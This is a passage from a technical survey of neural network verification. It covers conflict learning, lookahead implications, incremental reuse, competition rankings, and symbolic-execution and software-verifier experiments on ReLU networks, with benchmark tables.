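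NeuralSAT, which also learns conflicts but computes its bounds with faster methods, proved 135 of the ACAS Xu properties, so PICID's learned conflicts did not make up for its slower bound computation. However, NeuralSAT's proofs are less detailed and took much longer to check.

### Searching for implications in advance

BICCOS and PICID learn from parts that the search has already finished. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, look for useful facts before the search begins and again as it proceeds. Their method has three steps:

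1. Fix one unstable neuron in one phase.
2. Tighten the bounds on all the other neurons with a quick calculation.
3. If the bounds contradict each other, record that the neuron must be in the opposite phase. Otherwise, record every other neuron whose phase is now forced.

The verifier repeats this trial for both phases of every unstable neuron, so u neurons need 2u trials. Each trial fixes one phase and finds all the others that the quick bounds can show it forces, whereas Venus compares neurons in pairs. The results form an implication graph, with an arrow from each phase to every phase it forces.

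In the running example, assuming z4 > 1.6 and turning neuron 1 off gives a contradiction, so neuron 1 must be on. The same reasoning shows that neuron 2 must be on. With both on, z4 is at most 1/2, which proves the property without a split. Eight trials take more work than computing the five bounds in the direct search, but on a large network each trial may remove thousands of later parts.

Implications can also be combined. If neuron A being on forces B on, and B being on forces C on, a SAT solver can reject any part of the search with A on and C off without computing a bound. Davis and Wu repeat the trials when the verifier has established new phases for the whole problem, because new implications may then hold.

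The graph also shortens conflicts. If a conflict contains "A on, B on, D off" and A on forces B on, the verifier can drop B. If the graph alone shows that the phases clash, the verifier can follow the arrows backwards to at most two phases that cause it. When neither method works, the verifier adds the phases back one at a time, starting with those that tightened the bounds most in the trials. As soon as the bounds show a contradiction, it discards the rest.

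Davis and Wu added their method to versions of Marabou and α,β-CROWN that already learned conflicts through PICID and BICCOS:

| Verifier and benchmark | Properties proved | Violations found | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 99 → 124 | 24 → 24 | 40 → 15 |
| Marabou, digit networks | 102 → 137 | 27 → 29 | 122 → 85 |
| Marabou, SafeNLP | 242 → 266 | 596 → 575 | 238 → 235 |
| α,β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131 → 135 | 43 → 43 | 26 → 22 |
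| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 95 → 97 | 70 → 70 | 35 → 33 |

The method did much better on ACAS Xu, resolving 25 of the 40 problems that had run out of time. The average number of parts explored per proved property also fell, from 1,724 to 795.

The method's main weakness is that it can delay finding violations. On SafeNLP, a set of problems about language-processing networks, Marabou proved 24 more properties but found 21 fewer violations, so the number of timeouts barely changed. Davis and Wu explain that a proof has to cover every part of the search, while a violation needs only one input, and their method can reorder the search so that it reaches that input later. α,β-CROWN avoids this problem on the tested benchmarks because it first runs a fast attack to search for violations, which found every violation in the table before branch and bound began.

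The gains in α,β-CROWN are much smaller, partly because it had fewer unsolved problems left. Exploring fewer parts also saved it less time. On the CIFAR network in the table, the average number of parts fell by 71%, but the average time per proved property fell by only 10%. α,β-CROWN bounds many parts at once on a graphics processor, which may explain why removing some of them saves little time.

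Shorter conflicts may not account for most of the ACAS Xu gain either. The trials also tighten the starting bounds, because a bound that holds in both phases of a neuron always holds. They tightened bounds on 147 ACAS Xu problems, while the verifier shortened conflicts on only 27. The trials took 2.6% of the total time on ACAS Xu but 19% on the digit networks, where they sometimes ran for more than eight minutes.

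### Reusing conflicts for related questions

Users often ask a verifier a series of similar questions, such as how far they can change an image before the network's answer changes. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses the conflicts from one question in the next.

Reusing a conflict is safe if both questions concern the same network and every input that would violate the new property would also have violated the old one. We can therefore shrink the input region or make the property easier to satisfy, but we can't enlarge the region or make the property harder to satisfy. In the running example, "neuron 1 off" is a conflict for z4 ≤ 1.6 when the inputs lie between −2 and 2. It is still a conflict if we narrow the inputs to between −1 and 1 or loosen the property to z4 ≤ 1.8. It is no longer a conflict if the inputs can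 reach 3, because (−2, 3) turns neuron 1 off and gives z4 = 2.5. It is also not a conflict for z4 ≤ 1.4, because (−1, 2) turns neuron 1 off and gives z4 = 1.5.

The order in which a verifier tries distances therefore affects which conflicts it can reuse. If it fails to prove that an image is safe within a distance of 0.1 and then tries 0.05, it can reuse every conflict from the first attempt. If it then succeeds at 0.05 and tries 0.075, it can't reuse the conflicts from 0.05, but those from 0.1 are still valid.

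Full-length conflicts can help here because the new search may choose different splits and reach parts that contain an old conflict. Elsaleh and colleagues store the conflicts in a SAT solver, which checks each new part and fills in any phases that the old conflicts force. They tested the method in Marabou on three tasks: finding the largest safe distance, dividing an input region into smaller pieces, and finding a small set of input features that determines the network's answer. The method made verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

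### Where complete verifiers stand

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers each year on shared problems and hardware of equal cost. Verifiers earn ten points for a correct answer and lose 150 for an incorrect one, which discourages guessing. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools, with α,β-CROWN first, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT.

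The winner combines most of the techniques in this section. It uses a graphics processor to compute bounds, splits on phases when the bounds are too loose, and adds BICCOS cuts. For smaller networks, it can also pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, also learns from conflicts.

Ladner and colleagues scale the scores to give the best tool on each benchmark 100, so the final ranking doesn't show how many problems remain unsolved. The other experiments give a better idea. With Davis and Wu's method, α,β-CROWN settled 178 of 200 TinyImageNet problems, each within six minutes, on networks with millions of parameters. Marabou, running on four processor cores, still timed out after 20 minutes on 235 of 1,076 SafeNLP problems, although those networks have only 128 neurons each.

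## What happened when program-analysis tools were run on networks

The verifiers in VNN-COMP search over phases because researchers designed them for neural networks. A few groups instead wrote ReLU networks as ordinary code and ran program-analysis tools on that code.

### Following one path with DeepCheck

DeepCheck, Gopinath and colleagues' tool, avoids path explosion because it never searches for new paths. It runs the translated digit network on an image the user supplies. The actual pixel values determine which branch is taken at each step, and the tool records the branch conditions as formulas in the pixels. Programmers call this concolic or dynamic symbolic execution. Gopinath and colleagues tried it on ten training images, one of each digit. The network had an accuracy of about 92%.

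Gopinath and colleagues report that a straightforward symbolic executor can take considerable time just to build one path condition, before any solving starts. It records each operation as it happens and leaves simplification to the solver, so the expressions grow with each layer. A first-layer pre-activation in this network has 784 terms, one per pixel. A second-layer neuron adds up ten such expressions, so it has up to 7,840 terms. A third-layer neuron has up to 78,400, and the score for one digit has up to 784,000. Collecting the terms that share a pixel would reduce each expression to 784 coefficients and a constant.

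As DeepCheck runs the network, it records each neuron's current value and 784 coefficients, setting the coefficients to 0 if the neuron is off. To look for a misclassification, it makes one pixel p symbolic and leaves the others at their actual values. Every pre-activation then has the form B + Cp, so the path condition is at most 30 inequalities in one unknown, which together allow an interval of values for p. DeepCheck adds the requirement that a different digit gets the highest score and passes the problem to Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver.

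Each of the ten images had between one and 47 pixels that could change the network's answer without changing the activation pattern. An image of a 3 had only one, which DeepCheck found on its 346th attempt when it scanned from the top left corner. When DeepCheck ranked pixels by coefficient times pixel value, the same pixel came 21st. Gopinath and colleagues also tried changing two pixels at once, using the 39 highest-ranked pixels of each image. Of the 741 pairs, between 48 and 651 worked, depending on the image.

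A successful search gives a concrete misclassified image, but an unsuccessful one proves very little, because the search keeps the activation pattern fixed and changing a pixel can change the pattern. Suppose we start from (0.2, −1) in the running example and look for a violation of z4 ≤ 1 by changing x1. Neuron 4 is off at this input, and z4 can't exceed 0 while the neuron stays off. The search therefore finds nothing, even though raising x1 to 2 makes z4 equal to 1.5.

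### Enumerating every feasible path

In *Neural Network Verification with DSE* (2022), Böing, Howar and colleagues tried to enumerate all the feasible paths of a network and check a property on each. They compared two ways of discarding infeasible paths. The first writes out every combination of phases and checks them at the end. The second works layer by layer, extending each surviving partial path with every combination of phases in the next layer and dropping the infeasible ones before going on.

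Layer-by-layer checking saves more queries when it rules out more partial paths early. In the running example it saves none, because it takes 8 + 14 = 22 queries, while checking the 16 complete patterns takes 16. In a network with two inputs and two layers of ten neurons, the first layer has at most 56 feasible patterns out of 1,024. Layer-by-layer checking therefore takes at most 1,024 + 56 × 1,024 = 58,368 queries, while checking all the complete patterns takes more than a million.

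Böing and colleagues measured the following times on a server with 72 processors:

| Task | ReLUs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Enumerate all 524,288 paths, then check them | 19 | Unfinished after 5 days |
| Check after each layer | 19 | 5 hours |
| Check after each layer, in parallel | 19 | 50 minutes |
| Check after each layer, in parallel | 38 | 15 hours |
| Check one property on the feasible paths, in parallel | 38 | 5 minutes 25 seconds |
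| Solve the whole problem as one formula with MathSAT | 38 | 43 minutes |
| Solve the whole problem as one formula with Z3 | 38 | 5.9 days |

Pruning infeasible prefixes carries over from programs to networks, since a job that did not finish without it took an afternoon with it. Böing and colleagues found that only about 1% of patterns were feasible in their tests, which is about 5,000 patterns for 19 ReLUs. That percentage can hardly apply to the larger network, because 1% of 2^38 is 2.7 billion, and checking that many patterns in 5 minutes 25 seconds would take over eight million checks a second.

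But even with pruning, enumeration was slower than a good solver. MathSAT, which specialises in linear arithmetic, decided the property in 43 minutes without a list of paths, while enumerating the paths alone took 15 hours. An enumerator has to visit every feasible path, including those that could never come near a violation.

The list of paths can be reused to check other properties of the same network, and Böing and colleagues expect this reuse to make the method worthwhile. If every property took as long as the one they tested, the list would save about 38 minutes per property, so it would take 24 properties to make up for the 15 hours.

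The comparison with Z3 is fairer to enumeration, because the enumerator also used Z3 to check its paths. Enumeration and checking together were about nine times as fast as giving Z3 the whole formula, although they ran on many processors. Running in parallel made the smaller job six times as fast. If the speedup was the same for the larger job, a serial enumeration would have taken about 90 hours, compared with 142 for Z3.

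This is the closest thing here to a controlled test of path enumeration, since only the method changes and not the network or the property. But the comparison covers only one property on one network, and Böing and colleagues call their results preliminary and don't give the networks' architectures.

The running times also depended heavily on the solver. Z3 took about 200 times as long as MathSAT on the same problem. Checking all 524,288 paths at the end must have taken more than 0.8 seconds per path on average, whereas the specialised enumerators for the much larger ACAS Xu networks processed more than 700 paths a second on one laptop thread. The comparison is rough, because the networks and the kinds of query differ, but much of the five days was probably due to using a general-purpose solver on each path.

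### Storing the paths in a decision structure

An enumerator's results are more useful if other programs can search and combine them. In *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023), Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues store them in a typed affine decision structure, which works like a decision tree. Each internal node tests a linear inequality in the inputs, and each leaf holds the affine function that the network computes for the inputs that reach it. Symbolic execution builds the tree, and a solver helps remove tests whose outcome is already determined. In the running example, merging the parts that compute the same function would leave seven leaves for the ten feasible paths.

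Two such structures can be added, subtracted or chained together. Schlüter and colleagues trained two small networks to approximate exclusive-or on a square of inputs and subtracted one network's structure from the other's. The result gave the exact eight regions, near the centre of the square, where the networks' outputs differed by more than 0.3. A verifier that only proves a property or returns a counterexample would not identify all these regions.

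The structure can be exponentially larger than the network, so it doesn't remove path explosion. Combining two such structures can produce one whose size is the product of theirs. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers based on constraint solvers currently scale better. Schlüter and Nolte later extended the structure to partial symbolic execution to reduce path explosion.

### Software verifiers on network code

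The largest tests used off-the-shelf software verifiers, which take a C program with an assertion and try to prove that the assertion always holds or find an input that breaks it. In *NeuroCodeBench*, Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023) collected 607 such tasks, based on 32 networks and on components such as activation functions, and ran six leading tools from SV-COMP, the annual software verification competition. All six gave many wrong answers relative to right ones. About half of the undecided tasks were timeouts on the larger networks.

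*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) expanded the collection to 912 tasks and tested eight tools, mostly in their 2024 competition versions. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task. The tasks are almost evenly split between true and false assertions. On average, the tools answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% incorrectly, and left the rest undecided.

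Many of those tasks involve no ReLU network. Five categories do, with 631 tasks between them:

| Networks | Inputs | Hidden ReLUs | Tasks | CBMC correct | ESBMC correct | Pinaka correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with a limited slope | 2–4 | 8–48 | 108 | 55 | 16 | 14 |
| Networks that encode logical formulas | 5–144 | 15–1,152 | 96 | 41 | 16 | 1 |
| Approximations of a polynomial | 1 | 16–1,024 | 96 | 45 | 6 | 0 |
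| Reinforcement learning | 4–8 | 128–512 | 296 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability density | 3–14 | 64–192 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other five tools solved none of these tasks. Across all eight, about 5% of the answers on ReLU networks were correct and 0.7% were wrong.

CBMC's figures need some caution because it also reported 24 nonexistent violations on the networks that encode logical formulas. When Manino and colleagues ran those networks on the inputs CBMC gave, the assertion held. A tool that reports violations too readily will be right on many tasks that do contain one, even if it hasn't analysed them properly. ESBMC made no errors on the 912 tasks, so Manino and colleagues used it to study the effect of network size. They all help to develop ESBMC, but they left it unchanged for the study.

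ESBMC reached its limit early:

- **Limited slope:** ten of the 16 tasks it solved involve the smallest networks, with two layers of four ReLUs. On wider networks it solved only tasks with a violation to find.
- **Logical formulas:** it solved all 12 tasks with five inputs and four with eight inputs, but none with 13 or more. The tasks without a violation took considerably longer and were the first to time out as the networks grew.
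- **Polynomials:** it solved only the six simplest tasks.

The difference between tasks with and without a violation could come from path explosion, because a proof has to cover every path, or from the difficulty of the arithmetic, because finding one bad input is often easier than ruling out every possible one.

### Changes between tool versions

Manino and colleagues also ran the 2018 to 2026 competition versions of ESBMC on the same 912 tasks:

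| Version | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 83 |
| 2019 | 170 | 123 |
| 2020 | 166 | 123 |
| 2021 | 211 | 115 |
| 2022 | 421 | 315 |
| 2023 | 436 | 295 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 |

The 2022 and 2023 versions of ESBMC declared many unsafe programs safe because their implementation of k-induction, a method for proving facts about loops, was faulty. Counting only their correct answers therefore overstates their performance. ESBMC's developers discovered the fault after the release of the first NeuroCodeBench. SV-COMP included that benchmark from its 2024 edition, and the developers of several tools fixed errors before the competition. The larger benchmark joined SV-COMP in 2026 and had a smaller effect.

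Every row covers the same networks with the same paths, but the number of correct answers varied by a factor of almost four. A low score in any one year is therefore poor evidence about activation patterns.

### Arithmetic, libraries and merged paths

Software verifiers face a different problem from most network verifiers. The C programs use 32-bit floating-point numbers and round after almost every operation, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). This removes the main advantage of a fixed activation pattern, because a single affine function for the whole path may give a slightly different answer from the program. A precise analyser therefore has to keep every multiplication and addition in order. Solvers typically translate each multiplication into a circuit with many true-or-false variables, and these variables can easily outnumber the phases.

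Modelling rounding exactly matters for safety, because rounding can invalidate proofs about real-valued networks, according to evidence cited by Manino and colleagues. But it seems to have changed few verdicts in this benchmark, even though the software verifiers had the extra work of doing it on every task. The tasks on reinforcement learning and probability density come from VNN-COMP, whose verifiers had found violations in 208 of them. After translation into C, violations from 206 of the 208 still occurred. For the tasks without a known violation, Manino and colleagues had to rely on the VNN-COMP verifiers' answers, which assume exact real numbers.

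Mathematical library functions explain many of the wrong answers, but not the failures on ReLU networks. C programs call functions such as `expf` and `tanhf` from a standard library, and several verifiers either reject these calls or allow them to return almost any number. Manino and colleagues found such calls in 180 tasks, none of them in the five ReLU categories. Of these tasks, 140 cover individual functions and layers, and 40 cover Hopfield networks, an older recurrent design.

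When Manino and colleagues supplied C code for the missing functions, CBMC's wrong answers fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5. The total number of correct answers hardly rose, and ESBMC's correct answers fell from 162 to 147, probably because it had more code to analyse.

Some tools had trouble with much simpler features. CPAChecker stopped with an error at `memset`, a standard function that fills a block of memory, and the first stage of UAutomizer often failed on `fmax`, a natural way to write a ReLU. Across the benchmark, almost a third of the undecided results came within seconds, so in those cases the tools can't have run out of time exploring paths.

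CBMC and ESBMC, the two tools with the most correct answers, don't explore paths one by one either. They are bounded model checkers, which unroll loops and merge states to build one formula for the whole program. The number of activation patterns can still slow the solver, but their results don't measure how well path-by-path symbolic execution works. KLEE, which does work that way, was not among the eight tools.

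ESBMC may not have reached the solver on the larger networks. On the networks that encode logical formulas, its memory use rose with network size, then dropped to almost nothing above about 6,000 weights and biases. Manino and colleagues think it ran out of time at different stages, since symbolic execution usually needs less memory than solving. If so, it spent its 15 minutes on the largest networks turning the code into a formula and never began to search over phases.

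### How much the number of paths explains

Some of the failures occurred on networks with very few activation patterns. The smallest networks with a limited slope have eight ReLUs, so each has at most 256 patterns. ESBMC solved ten of the 18 tasks on these networks. With exact real numbers, solving 256 linear programs of this size would take a tiny fraction of 15 minutes, so the number of patterns can't be why ESBMC failed on the other eight tasks.

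The polynomial networks provide further evidence, because ESBMC solved only six of their 96 tasks even though the networks have only one input. The largest has a single layer of 1,024 ReLUs and therefore at most 1,025 patterns on the entire number line. Each task covers an interval only 0.1 wide, which probably contains far fewer patterns. A program could also test every input in a task. Between 1 and 2, for instance, an interval 0.1 wide contains about 840,000 different 32-bit numbers. Manino and colleagues worked out the correct answers by running the networks on every such number between −2 and 3.

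These networks have up to 2^1024 conceivable activation patterns, but few are feasible. A tool that merges all paths doesn't determine beforehand which are feasible, so path structure could still slow it down. A tool that checked feasibility at each neuron would follow at most 1,025 paths, but each check would have to account for rounding.

Software verifiers also struggle with code that has no ReLUs. Manino and colleagues cite earlier work in which such tools failed to prove that different matrix multiplication algorithms were equivalent once the arrays exceeded 10 × 10 × 10. Ordinary matrix multiplication has only one path, because its loops don't branch on the values in the arrays.

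The number of feasible patterns therefore explains little of the measured failure. The tools usually fail on the arithmetic or on unsupported code before a network is large enough for that number to matter. If those problems disappeared, the number of patterns would become a serious obstacle, at least for networks with many inputs and many unstable neurons, such as the formula networks with 144 inputs and up to 1,152 ReLUs.

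NeuroCodeBench can't separate these causes further, because a larger network has both more operations to analyse and more conceivable patterns. A cleaner experiment would keep the code, the solver and the number format fixed and change only the number of feasible patterns. In the running example, we could compare the square where both inputs lie between 0.1 and 0.4, which has two patterns, with the equally large square where they lie between 0.6 and 0.9, which has one. On a larger network, similar pairs of regions could differ by thousands of patterns. Arithmetic would be the main cause of the slowness if a tool took about as long on both regions, and path structure would be the main cause if its time grew with the number of patterns.
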